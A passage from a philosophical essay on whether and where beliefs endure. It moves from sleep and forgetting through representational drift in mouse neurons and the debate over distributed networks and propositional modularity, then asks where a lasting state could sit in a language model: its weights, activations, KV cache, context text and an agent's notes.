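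Pitt, by contrast, denies that a sleeping person literally believes anything. In Pitt's view, saying that she believes something means that she affirms it when she consciously considers it, just as saying that she sings well means that her singing is good when she sings. But a good singer differs from a bad one even when both are asleep, because of her training and voice. Something about the sleeping woman must also explain why she would affirm a particular thought in the morning and not its opposite. Pitt could accept that this condition lasts all night and still refuse to call it a belief.

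### Three ways for the same belief to last

When people say that a belief has lasted ten years, they could mean that the same physical structure has stayed in place, like an inscription on a stone. They could mean that the structure has changed, perhaps completely, but the believer has been in the relevant partial state the whole time. Or they could mean that the state lapsed and something produced it again when the believer needed it.

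A belief can persist through sleep. If Alex's belief is a condition that affects what she would say and do when she is able to respond, she can be in that condition all night. She can't answer questions while she is unconscious, but she can still have the belief, just as she can when her mouth is too full to speak. Whether the same connections between neurons support the belief in the morning is a separate question.

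Forgetting, by contrast, can end a belief. Suppose the woman forgot at thirty that kangaroos are marsupials and read it in a magazine at forty. If asked in between, she would have said that she had no idea. She now has a belief with the same content as before, but the old belief ended and a new one began. If she had only been unable to recall the answer one afternoon and then remembered it in the bath, we would say that she had believed it all along, because she recovered it from her own memory instead of having to learn it again. Some cases fall in between. People can often relearn something faster than they first learned it, so some trace of the old belief may have survived without being enough for them to count as believing it.

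A student who forgets a formula but can always derive it again is harder to classify, because his ability to produce the formula lasts even when his memory of it doesn't. Whether he believed it all along depends on which of these partial states is the belief. A similar choice arises for language models, which compute their activations again for each input.

Whether a partial state endures can depend on which features define it, as computer memory shows. The main memory of most computers stores each binary digit as an electric charge, which soon leaks away. A circuit therefore reads and rewrites every cell, typically at least once every 64 milliseconds. Reading a cell disturbs its charge, so for a few billionths of a second the digit exists only as a voltage in the attached circuitry, which then restores the cell. A computer storing a 1 thus repeatedly leaves and returns to the partial state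 "this cell is fully charged", but it stays continuously in the partial state "the cell or its circuitry is carrying a 1".

This makes constant renewal look less extravagant than Stratman suggests, since a cheap circuit can do it. But the circuit can only copy a digit that the memory still holds, while his imaginary creature would have to recover what had already been lost.

The memory cell also shows why staying in a partial state is not quite enough for endurance. After each rewriting, the cell holds a 1 because it held a 1 before. Now suppose that a faulty program keeps writing a 1 into the cell whatever it contains. The cell may never stop holding a 1, but it is no longer preserving anything, because it would hold a 1 now even if it had held a 0 earlier. So for a stored state *P* to endure from time *t*₁ to time *t*₂, two things must be true. The system must be in *P* throughout,

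$$s(t) \in P \quad \text{for every } t \text{ from } t_1 \text{ to } t_2,$$

and it must be in *P* later at least partly because it was in *P* earlier. This requirement suits beliefs that a person keeps in memory. It suits beliefs about what she is looking at less well, because her eyes may keep renewing those.

### Neurons that change while performance stays the same

Something similar to the rewritten memory seems to happen in brains. Over days or weeks, different neurons can become active during a familiar task, or the same neurons' activity can come to indicate something different, while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this "representational drift".

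In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) trained five mice to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. White walls at the start meant the reward was to the left, and black walls meant it was to the right. The next stretch of corridor looked the same in both cases. Once the mice had mastered the task, the researchers tracked individual neurons for about a month in the posterior parietal cortex, a region that helps link what an animal sees to how it moves.

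On any one day, about 29% of the active neurons carried information about which kind of trial it was, but only about 2% were informative on every day that the researchers could identify them. After about 20 days, a neuron whose activity had tracked the task was more likely to have lost or changed that relationship than to have kept it. The mice still performed almost perfectly, even on the first few trials of each day, so they didn't seem to be forgetting the task overnight and relearning it. The region also mattered to the task. When the researchers suppressed its activity in other mice, the proportion of correct turns fell from about 85% to just above chance.

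A mouse can keep a learned response without the same neurons doing the same thing each time. This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that the same physical structure has to remain, but it doesn't show that the storage changed. The researchers recorded neural activity while the mice were running, and that activity is more like an occurrent thought than a standing belief. The connections between neurons might have been more stable. The model in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* shows that random changes in how easily neurons fire can make their responses drift while the connections stay fixed. Some drift may not come from memory at all, since *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes part of it to changes in how animals take in a stimulus.

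The experiment also doesn't show that mice have beliefs. A mouse that turns left at white walls has one useful disposition, but a dispositionalist would want a wider pattern, such as the mouse looking for another route if the left arm were blocked. A representationalist would want evidence of a stored content that the mouse could use in other inferences. Drift shows one way a brain could keep a belief while its activity changed, but not that any particular belief lasts this way.

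Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, found even more thorough drift in the piriform cortex, which processes smells. They followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days and presented four or eight odours every eight days. They then trained a classifier to identify the odour from activity in the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff. It was right 74% of the time on the first day and 33% on day 32, where chance was 25%.

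In another experiment, researchers paired one odour with a foot shock in five mice. The mice kept retreating from that odour for the rest of the experiment, but their neural response to it drifted about as fast as their responses to neutral odours. Daily exposure to an odour slowed the drift to less than half the usual rate, but this effect ended when the exposure stopped.

The learned fear in these mice could depend on a stable structure outside the piriform cortex. Schoonover and colleagues suggest that this region may not be what determines an odour's identity. The olfactory bulb sends signals to the piriform cortex and several other regions, and *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports relatively stable responses in the bulb over months.

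### Whether a stable readout survives

The rest of the brain can go on using a region whose activity keeps changing partly because, as in the earlier example with two units, activity can change a lot without changing a weighted sum of it. With hundreds of neurons, there are far more ways for this to happen. Driscoll and colleagues found that a decoder, a formula for working out the kind of trial from neural activity, still did better than chance on later days, although it got worse over time. It kept working partly because neurons usually gained or lost a preference for one kind of trial. Reversing a preference would have pushed the decoder toward the wrong answer, but fewer than 5% of neurons did this.

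Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, reanalysed recordings from four of these mice. They looked for a single set of weights that could recover a mouse's position, speed and heading on every day. The weights they found worked better than they would have if the drift had been random, but less well than weights fitted to each day separately. Allowing the weights to change by roughly 12–25% per session was enough to match the daily ones. A downstream neuron would therefore gradually lose information if its connections stayed fixed, but could retain it by continually adjusting them.

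Rule and colleagues found their fixed weights using data from all the days, including each mouse's actual location. Such weights could exist without any neuron using them, and a partial state that nothing in the brain responds to would be a poor candidate for a belief. The weights are not just a result of fitting all the days together, though, since the same method did worse on simulated data with random drift.

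More recent recordings suggest that the relations between activity patterns can be much more stable than the patterns themselves. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, tracked more than 110,000 neurons in six mice that walked around a figure-8 maze in up to 14 sessions over 47 days. When they compared the activity at each place in the maze between sessions, the correlation averaged 0.47 for neighbouring sessions and 0.12 for the sessions furthest apart. But places that produced similar activity in one session still did so in others, and the correlation between these patterns of similarity averaged 0.957. Rotating a map similarly moves nearly every point but keeps the distances between them the same. This stability may not hold everywhere in the brain, because Schoonover and colleagues found that the relations between responses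 to different odours drifted too.

*Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) simulates a population of neurons whose preferred directions drift over time. Correlations between the neurons show how far apart their preferred directions are, but not which way any of them points. The decoder starts with accurate information about each neuron. Each day, it updates its estimates using the previous day's estimates and the new activity, without being told the true direction. It remains accurate long after a fixed decoder has fallen to chance, although its errors eventually build up.

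The decoder works best when a few neurons change suddenly and the rest stay the same, because small changes are easy to confuse with noise. Micou and O'Leary estimate that about 74% of the changes in the parietal recordings were sudden. They present the decoder as a best case, and no one yet knows whether brains do anything like this.

If they do, a memory could last even though both the neurons' responses and the way other neurons read them changed. The match between the two would last, and today's match would depend on yesterday's, much as what is rewritten to a memory cell depends on what the cell held before.

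Learning could still disturb that match. Driscoll and colleagues tested this by teaching two of their mice a third wall pattern and then a fourth, each with its own correct turn. Neurons that responded to the new patterns were more likely than randomly chosen ones to have responded to the old patterns in the previous ten days. Despite this overlap, the mice learned the new associations and kept performing well on the old ones.

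## Whether one belief can be separated from the rest

The overlap in the mice suggests that the same neurons or connections serve many memories at once. If so, it is hard to see what makes any one memory a state in its own right. Ramsey and colleagues argue that a certain kind of neural network can give correct answers without having a separate state for any of the facts involved. They conclude that if human memory works this way, there are no such things as beliefs.

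Philosophers call that conclusion eliminativism. It says that beliefs don't exist, just as chemists concluded that there was no phlogiston, the substance that burning things were once supposed to give off. Showing that common sense has a bad theory of belief would not be enough to prove this. Ptolemy was badly wrong about how the planets move, but Copernicus didn't show that Ptolemy's planets don't exist. So Ramsey and colleagues need to show that the better theory contains nothing similar enough to a belief to count as one. They admit that deciding what is similar enough is a judgment call.

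Their thesis is also conditional. They claim that if networks of this kind are the right account of human memory, then there are no beliefs. They don't argue that the networks are the right account, and in 1990 they thought it was too early to tell. Someone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can accept the conditional and conclude that human memory must work in some other way.

### What common sense expects

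The argument depends on what Ramsey and colleagues call propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs, as ordinarily understood, are functionally discrete, have meaning, and cause other mental states and behaviour. A person can gain or lose a functionally discrete belief separately from her other beliefs, and it can be active while they are inactive.

Suppose Henry knows that his car keys are hidden in the refrigerator. He takes a nap and wakes up having forgotten where they are, but nothing else. The story makes sense. Ramsey and colleagues think a belief requires some others, since nobody who had never heard of cars or refrigerators could have this one. But they argue that once Henry has the necessary background, this belief can come and go while the others stay as they are.

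Their other main example is Inspector Clouseau. The butler tells Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief alone would have been enough for that conclusion. On the common-sense view, there is still a fact about which one he used. He may have thought only of the train, although he has long known that the hotel was closed. He may instead have thought only of the hotel, or used both beliefs.

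Henry's case is about separate change and Clouseau's is about separate causal activity. A system could have one of these features without the other.

Meaning is relevant because ordinary generalisations about belief mention what people believe. For example, someone who thinks that snow in the mountains would delay the train, and then hears that it has snowed there, will typically conclude that the train will be late. Such generalisations group people by the content of their beliefs, however much they differ in other ways, so common sense treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as having something psychologically in common.

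Most models of memory before the 1980s fitted this picture well. In one type, the semantic network, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else. She can also check whether a particular search of the memory activated that node.

### Networks A and B

An engineer can build a neural network with one unit for each thing it represents, so that its structure mirrors the structure of what it knows. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call this a local representation. Ramsey and colleagues are concerned with distributed storage, in which each item is spread over many weights and each weight serves many items. They also require that the individual units in the middle of the network have no straightforward meaning, and that researchers offer the network as a rival to other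 psychological theories, not as an account of the hardware that might implement one.

Their example, Network A, classifies simple sentences about animals as true or false. It has 16 input units, one output unit, and a layer of four "hidden" units between them. Each sentence is encoded as sixteen 1s and 0s, eight for the animal and eight for the rest. For example, "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. An output near 1 counts as "true" and one near 0 as "false". The training set contained ten true sentences and six false ones. A dash marks a combination that was left out of the training set.

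| | fur | paws | fleas | legs | scales | fins | gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have... | true | true | true | true | false | false | – |
| Cats have... | true | true | true | – | – | false | false |
| Fish have... | – | – | false | false | true | true | true |

Ramsey and colleagues trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. They then tested two sentences it had not been trained on, and the network correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales". The codes for "Dogs have legs" and "Cats have legs" each contain eight 1s, six of them in the same places. This overlap helps explain the result, because what the network learned about one sentence partly carried over to the other.

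Network A has, in a clear sense, stored the information that dogs have fur, but it is much harder to say where. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights. It also has five biases, which are numbers that units add to their totals whatever the input. Many of these numbers contribute both to the verdict on "Dogs have fur" and to verdicts on other sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no distinct state or part of the network represents any particular proposition. They think it makes no sense even to ask whether the representation of one proposition played a causal role in a computation.

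They then trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, this addition would be one new node. Networks A and B differ in many places, and the differences do not correspond systematically to the extra sentence. Training on a few more or a few fewer sentences would give another network, as different from A and B as they are from each other. All these networks store the information that dogs have fur. But Ramsey and colleagues think the networks have nothing in common that a theory of networks could use in a law, so for such a theory they form a "chaotically disjunctive set".

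The comparison between A and B is weaker than it looks because training usually begins from random weights. Two networks trained on the same sixteen sentences would normally end up with different weights too. A better test of whether a network can gain just one proposition would be to start with the trained Network A and look for a change that adds the new sentence without altering the other sixteen answers.

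The published codes show that such a change exists. "Fish have eggs" is 11110000 11001000. Its ninth digit is 1, while the ninth digit of all sixteen original sentences is 0. An input of 0 contributes nothing to the next layer, so the weights leading out of the ninth input unit could have any values without affecting the original answers. An engineer could set these four weights, one for each hidden unit, so that "Fish have eggs" gives each hidden unit exactly the same total as "Fish have fins" does. The network would then give the same output for both sentences, above 0.9. Changing four weights would have added one proposition, and changing them back would remove it.

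This trick works only because the original sentences don't use one of the input units. It wouldn't help her make the network reject "Dogs have fur" without disturbing its other answers. It would also affect the network's response to "Dogs have eggs", which uses the same unit. But it shows that a proposition can be added separately even to the network meant to illustrate the problem.

### Hidden codes, activations and dispositions

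Ramsey and colleagues discuss three suggestions about where a network like theirs might have discrete beliefs after all. One is that the network encodes beliefs discretely, but in a way that is hard to see. A word processor, for example, may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, so nobody could find the sentence by glancing through the memory. But someone who knew enough about the system could erase that sentence without changing the others. Perhaps trained networks have a similar hidden code.

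Ramsey and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a hidden code in the network, and that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument. They reply that the critic has to give some reason to think there is one. This is a reasonable demand, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that questions about a particular proposition's role are senseless. If a hidden code might be found, those questions make sense and we just don't know the answers. In that case, the difficulty of identifying symbols in a network is only weak evidence that common sense is wrong about the network. Experiments that edit single facts in language models are one way to look for a hidden code.

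Another suggestion is that the belief is a pattern of activation. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", the activations of its four hidden units are 21, 75, 73 and 12. Each sentence produces its own four numbers, which one can treat as a point in a four-dimensional space, and the point looks like a discrete state. The kangaroo example was meant to refute this idea, since the pattern exists only while the network has the sentence as its input. Ramsey and colleagues add that at any moment a person has an enormous number of beliefs, but a network has at most one overall pattern of activation. This is a good argument against identifying standing beliefs with activation patterns, though an activation pattern could still be something like an occurrent thought.

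The remaining suggestion is that the belief is a disposition, the network's tendency to produce that pattern whenever it receives the sentence. The network has this tendency even when it is processing something else or nothing at all, and it can have many such tendencies at once. Ramsey and colleagues accept that these dispositions endure, but object that the dispositions are not independently active.

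Suppose a network that has learned about Clouseau's case responds "true" to "The butler is lying". It is also disposed to respond "true" to "The hotel is closed" and "The train is out of service". Ramsey and colleagues see no way to make sense of the claim that only one of these two dispositions contributed to its answer about the butler, because the same weights underlie them all.

A network is disposed to accept a sentence when its weights meet a certain condition, which many different sets of weights can meet. So Ramsey and colleagues in effect grant that a network can be in many enduring partial states at once, which Block and Fodor could not get from a single machine table state. But Ramsey and colleagues deny that these states can act separately.

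Critics also doubted that such networks were serious models of memory. Some said that a network might learn twenty propositions but never several thousand, a doubt that language models have since made look misplaced. Others pointed out that Henry can learn where his keys are just by being told, whereas Network A would need extensive retraining to learn one new sentence. Ramsey and colleagues offered some defence of the networks, but noted that their thesis didn't need it. The thesis is about what follows if such networks are right about human memory, so it could be true even if they are wrong, though it would then give no reason to doubt that people have beliefs.

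### How much common sense is committed to

Ramsey and colleagues start from the premise that no discrete, identifiable part of the network represents a given proposition, and infer that the representation of that proposition plays no causal role. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that this follows only if a cause has to be a discrete part, which Ramsey and colleagues never argue. Researchers who study distributed representations generally take them to have effects.

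She adds that a state can be discrete in one science without being discrete in the science below it. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in molecular genetics, although she thinks the chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. This is a poor example, because the mutation that causes the disease replaces a single base at a known position in the DNA, and biochemists already knew this when she wrote. A solvent company is a better example. A bank may lend to a company because the company is solvent, although no single account contains its solvency. But solvency is only one condition on the accounts, while a person has thousands of beliefs. Egan's general point does not show that thousands of conditions on the same weights could change independently.

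Egan also questions whether people lose beliefs one at a time. In her version of the story, Henry wakes up having forgotten that he unplugged the phone. He must then also have stopped believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. We usually count these as different beliefs, so it is doubtful that anyone ever loses exactly one. Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, likewise denies that ordinary beliefs are basically discrete. He thinks common sense includes a moderate holism, in which what counts as a given belief depends partly on the beliefs around it, though some discreteness is still possible.

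If that is right, a network has to meet a weaker standard to count as having beliefs. The fact that learning one new fact changes its answers to several closely related questions is no reason to deny that it has beliefs, because the same thing happens to Henry. It would be a better reason if learning that fish have eggs made the network answer that dogs don't have fur. So the test is whether the changed answers are related in meaning to the new fact, and that is a matter of degree.

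The theories that Ramsey and colleagues use as a contrast have a similar difficulty. Egan notes that a mind that stored its beliefs as inner sentences would not have enough sentences for everything a person believes. Defenders of such theories therefore say that the mind stores only some beliefs explicitly and that the rest are dispositions. They can hardly object to a network just because some of its beliefs would be dispositions too.

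Egan, who calls her own view minimalism, holds that in common-sense psychology people treat beliefs as internal causes of behaviour without assuming anything about how the brain realises them. As evidence, she cites research showing that children have acquired the concepts of belief and desire by the age of six or seven. Nothing suggests that children of that age have opinions about whether the internal causes of behaviour are discrete. Adults mostly agree about who believes what, even though few could say what a belief is made of.

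Minimalism still places some conditions on what happens inside a believer. Egan imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists move its limbs and mouth by remote control. Its behaviour doesn't come from beliefs of its own, so it would not be a believer by common-sense standards.

Someone who accepts minimalism can still find the Clouseau example persuasive. A person who knows nothing about brains can understand the remark that Clouseau wasn't thinking about the hotel. Egan herself accepts that common sense is committed to something like propositional modularity, and denies only that this requires discrete parts. How ordinary people would describe such cases is partly an empirical question. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Stich (1994) complains that philosophers, including himself, have kept trying to answer it by reflection alone.

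Stich also came to doubt the last step of the argument he had helped to write, which concludes that there are no beliefs if common sense is wrong to think that beliefs are discrete. *Do True Believers Exist?* explains that whether this follows depends on how the word "belief" gets its reference. If a word refers only to things that fit nearly all of a theory's description of them, then small mistakes in the theory would be enough to show that beliefs don't exist, and neither would most of what science now recognises. If a word refers to whatever people have been trying to talk about, however poorly they understood it, hardly any mistake would be enough, and one could say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. Stich once looked for a theory between these two, but he now thinks that there is no correct theory of reference for such cases, so eliminativism is probably neither true nor false.

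These doubts are about what to call the states in a network. They don't settle whether one stored item can change while the others stay the same, which depends on how the network works.

### A memory with two items

A memory with only two weights is enough to show that this can happen. To look something up, a user presents a key, which is a pair of numbers. The memory multiplies each number by the corresponding weight and adds the results. Let the two keys be

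$$\mathbf{k}_1 = \frac{(1,\ 1)}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \mathbf{k}_2 = \frac{(1,\ -1)}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The memory should return 3 for the first key and 1 for the second. To store these values, multiply each key by its value and add the results:

$$\mathbf{w} = 3\,\mathbf{k}_1 + 1\,\mathbf{k}_2 = \frac{(4,\ 2)}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Looking up the first key gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3, and looking up the second gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Storage here is fully distributed, since each value depends on both weights.

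Now suppose that the second value should be 5 instead of 1. Adding four times the second key to the weights gives

$$\mathbf{w}' = \frac{(4,\ 2)}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{(4,\ -4)}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{(8,\ -2)}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The second key now returns (8 + 2)/2 = 5. Both weights have changed, and one has changed sign, but the first key still returns (8 − 2)/2 = 3.

This works because the two keys are at right angles. Multiplying them together in the same way gives (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1))/2 = 0, so adding any amount of the second key to the weights does not change what the first key returns. The partial state "the first key returns 3" is the set of all pairs of weights that give that result, and these pairs form a straight line. Changing the second value only moved the memory along this line.

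The memory therefore meets the part of propositional modularity that Henry's case illustrates, because one item can change while another stays the same, even though no weight belongs to either. Someone who only compared the weights before and after, as Ramsey and colleagues compared Networks A and B, would see that all the weights had changed and might conclude that the change was not specific to any one item.

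When the keys overlap, the same kind of update to one value also changes the other. Take the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose product is 0.6 instead of 0. The weights (3, −1) return the same values as before, 3 for the first key and 1 for the second. To raise the second value to 5, the user again adds four times the second key, which makes the weights (5.4, 2.2). The second key now returns 5, but the first returns 5.4. The first value has risen by 2.4, which is the intended change of 4 multiplied by the overlap of 0.6.

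The user could have avoided this by adding (0, 5) instead. The weights would then be (3, 4), and the keys would return 3 and 5. So the user can still change one item without changing the other when their keys overlap, but she has to take the first key into account when changing the second item, which in this case requires a larger change to the weights.

A more serious limit is that two weights can't hold three independent values. In the original memory, looking up a third key, (1, 0), returns the first weight, which is about 2.83 before the change and 5.66 after it. Nobody could change the second value while keeping both the first and the third the same. A memory with a thousand weights can hold at most a thousand independent values in this way. Any further keys return values that the others determine, much as what Henry believes about the phone determines whether he believes he unplugged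 something.

Interference comes from the same overlap that allows a network to generalise, so it isn't purely a defect. Network A could judge "Cats have legs" correctly because the code for that sentence resembled the code for "Dogs have legs". In a memory like the two-item one, if the codes of all sentences were at right angles, learning about dogs would have no effect on judgements about cats. The arithmetic doesn't carry over exactly to Network A, because its hidden units do more than add things up. But any network that generalises is likely to have some interference between its items.

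A similar point applies to concepts. Egan discusses Martin Davies's argument that someone who infers that Oscar is unmarried because he is a bachelor, and infers the same about Elmer, must use a single inner state in both inferences. Distributed networks seem to lack such states. In an example from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, a network's patterns for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar have a family resemblance, but no part is exactly the same in all three. Egan replies that common sense requires only a common capacity, whatever underlies it. Another possible reply is that different patterns may satisfy a common condition without having a common part. The activations (1, 2) and (5, −1) had no number in common, yet a unit that took the right weighted sum got 2.2 from both. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a given network's coffee patterns have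 something like this in common.

### Which belief did the work

The two-item memory is less useful for understanding Clouseau's case. Every lookup uses both weights, so it might seem that both items must be active each time. In *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) attribute a similar idea to Ramsey and colleagues, that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too.

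The memory shows that this doesn't follow. Its original weights were 3**k**₁ + 1**k**₂, so looking up the second key gives

$$3\,(\mathbf{k}_1 \cdot \mathbf{k}_2) + 1\,(\mathbf{k}_2 \cdot \mathbf{k}_2) = 0 + 1 = 1.$$

The first item contributes nothing to this answer, which would have been the same if the item's value had been 300. Forster and Saidel built a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. Forster and Saidel conclude that common-sense psychology and neural network theories complement each other.

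Critics can object that no feature of the network is both truly distributed and able to act separately. They could make the same objection about the two-item memory. Its state can be described by how much of each key the weights contain, instead of by the two weights themselves. The state is then (3, 1) before the change and (3, 5) after it. Each item has its own number in this description, so the storage looks local.

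That is true, but it helps the other side more. The memory physically contains only the weights, and they are shared. If shared weights count as local whenever some other description separates the items, then many networks that look thoroughly mixed might be local too. They would have the sort of hidden discrete code that Ramsey and colleagues said would undermine their argument.

Even so, the arithmetic does not reproduce Clouseau's case. His belief about the hotel is relevant to whether the butler is lying, but it may have played no part in his conclusion. In the memory, a relevant item always contributes to the result. The first item was inactive because it was irrelevant to the key that the user presented. If a user presents the sum of the two keys, both items are relevant, and the memory returns 3 + 1 = 4.

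For that to happen, a system would need to work in stages. It might first retrieve the fact about the train and then draw a conclusion from it, without ever retrieving the fact about the hotel. Network A can't do this, because it goes from a sentence to a verdict in a single pass. Its failure to capture Clouseau's case may therefore be due less to distributed storage than to its inability to reason in steps. A network that did reason in steps could store both facts in the same weights and still use only one of them.

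The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to identify the active belief without finding a separate state for it. A belief caused an action, he proposed, if the person would not have done it without the belief. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. She would not have dialled if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she would have dialled whether or not she believed that cats have fur. This test seems to identify the right belief, and it would work equally well for a network with distributed storage.

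Stich uses the Clouseau example against this proposal. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train and never thought of the hotel. If he hadn't believed the train was out of service, he might well have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then imply that the belief about the train didn't cause the conclusion, although it did. Stich adds that such cases are common, because people often have several beliefs that would lead them to the same conclusion.

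The objection works against a test that looks only at the conclusion. Without his belief about the train, Clouseau would still have decided that the butler was lying, but he would have thought about the hotel first, and it might have taken him longer. A better test would therefore compare the steps that led to the conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. In a network, that means using its activations partway through to identify which facts it has retrieved, which is one of the things researchers try to do with probes.

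## Where a lasting state could be in a language model

A network's activations may show which facts it has retrieved, but they last only a moment. A language model in use has other places where information could last. Its weights are stored in a file, the software that runs it saves some results for each token, the text of the conversation accumulates, and many systems also write notes to files outside the model.

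Any large model has learned from its training text that kangaroos are marsupials. But suppose Henry types "The keys are in the refrigerator" into a chatbot just before the nap that makes him forget. Training could not have taught any model where the keys are, so when Henry wakes up and asks, the chatbot can help him only if something has preserved what he typed.

### Weights and activations

A model's weights last until its developers train it further or delete every copy, so what the model has learned about kangaroos is present in every conversation, whatever the topic.

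Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe a model completing "Michael Jordan plays" with "basketball", by the same kind of steps that lead from "Kangaroos are a kind of" to "marsupial". Nothing about Michael Jordan needs to bring up marsupials, so one stored fact can be active while another is idle, even though most of the same weights take part in both cases. (In "mixture-of-experts" models, a router picks only a few of many MLP subnetworks for each token, so some weights sit out altogether.)

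The activations in this example belong to one forward pass, the trip through the layers that produces one token. They are too short-lived to be standing beliefs, as Ramsey and colleagues argued about activation patterns in general.

### Saved vectors and the text behind them

A model could not hold a conversation if it lost everything after each token. Each attention layer therefore computes two more vectors for every token. The key vector works like an index entry, and the value vector holds information for later use. The software saves both in a store called the KV cache. (Key vectors have nothing to do with Henry's car keys.)

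When the model reaches a later token, the layer computes a query vector **q** and compares it with every saved key vector **k**ᵢ. Each earlier position gets a score and then a share,

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{k}_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where *d* is the length of the vectors. The layer adds up the value vectors in proportion to these shares.

Suppose Henry also mentioned a dentist's appointment, and the only two earlier positions are "refrigerator" and "Tuesday". When he asks about his car keys, their scores might be 4 and 0, which gives "refrigerator" a share of about 98%. When he asks about the dentist, the scores might be 0 and 4, and the share for "refrigerator" falls to about 2%. So one remembered item can be active while another has almost no effect, although no share is ever exactly zero.

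Real models do this on a large scale. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that when Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, makes its prediction at the 101st token, it uses 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information connects an entity with its attribute. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which models add matching "binding" vectors to both, which could be how a model connects the car keys with the refrigerator.

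A small, preliminary experiment by Beckmann and Butlin shows that the saved vectors can affect an answer in ways that the text alone doesn't determine. They used a conversation that had led the model Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as a conscious being. They shifted the saved vectors for the model's own earlier turns by about 15% in sixteen layers and left the text unchanged. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. With the original vectors, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and with the shifted vectors, it called itself a "language model" every time.

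Once the model has computed the vectors for a token, they stay the same, because each position draws only on earlier ones. The vectors for Henry's sentence therefore remain in the cache as the conversation grows. But if he adds, "I've moved them to the drawer," a competent model will now say that the car keys are in the drawer. The candidate for a belief is therefore a condition on the whole cache, namely that the model would answer "refrigerator" if asked where the car keys are. Henry's new sentence ends that condition, even though everything that produced it is still stored.

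In some recent models, most layers keep a recurrent state instead of a separate entry for each token. This state is a fixed-size set of numbers that the model updates as it reads. The same numbers have to hold both what Henry said about his car keys and what he said about the dentist, much as the same weights hold many facts.

The cache often doesn't last a whole conversation. If Henry's next message goes to a different server, the software normally runs the whole transcript through the model again and builds a new cache there, because moving the old one would be impractical. If the model is the same, the new vectors are almost identical to the old ones.

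But the old vectors for Henry's sentence didn't produce the new ones. Both came from the text, so only the text endured. Things are different when the cache holds something the model hasn't yet written. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." A feature for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the next line, which ended with "a starving rabbit". If a different model took over after the words "His hunger", it would get the words without the plan and might end the line with "habit" instead.

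### Notes that an agent keeps

Developers increasingly use language models inside agents, which are systems that act, observe what happens and adjust. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent as a model plus a harness, the code that builds prompts, calls tools and manages state. The model is a function without memory, so the harness has to store anything the agent needs later.

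A harness can maintain a lasting state by keeping a long context and compressing the older parts when the context fills up. It can also save notes in a file or database and search them later, by keyword or by comparing vectors. Developers can train the model further on what has happened, but this changes the weights for everyone who uses that copy.

If Henry's chatbot keeps notes, it might write "Henry's car keys are in the refrigerator" to a file. The next day, when Henry asks where his keys are in a new conversation, the harness or the model searches the file, and the harness puts that line into the context. Until then, the note has no effect. Someone could delete it without changing the other notes. The file fits the claim that beliefs are functionally discrete better than any other part of the system, because it is a list of separate sentences, as memory is in the older theories that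 Ramsey and colleagues used as a contrast.

| Where | How long it lasts | What can change meanwhile | Can one item be active without another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until developers train the model further | The text, the activations and the hardware | Yes, when a question brings up one fact and not others |
| Activations of one forward pass | Until the model produces the next token | Other activations in later layers | Yes, but only during that pass |
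| Saved key and value vectors | Until the software clears the cache | The rest of the conversation | Yes, by degrees |
| Text of the context | Until the conversation ends or the harness shortens the text | The cache, the hardware and even the model | Yes, through the vectors that the model computes from it |
| An agent's notes | Until a person or program deletes them | Everything else in the system | Yes, when a search finds one note and not others |

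After the next token, the kangaroo fact is still in the weights, and Henry's sentence is still in the text and the cache. When the conversation ends, the kangaroo fact remains, but Henry's sentence survives only if the company saved the transcript or the agent made a note. If he opens a new conversation without either, the chatbot can tell him about kangaroos but not where his car keys are.

Retraining, by contrast, can disturb what the model learned about kangaroos, but it leaves any transcript or note unchanged. The retrained model could read the old transcript and tell Henry where to look. It would first have to compute a new cache, because key and value vectors work only with the weights that computed them.

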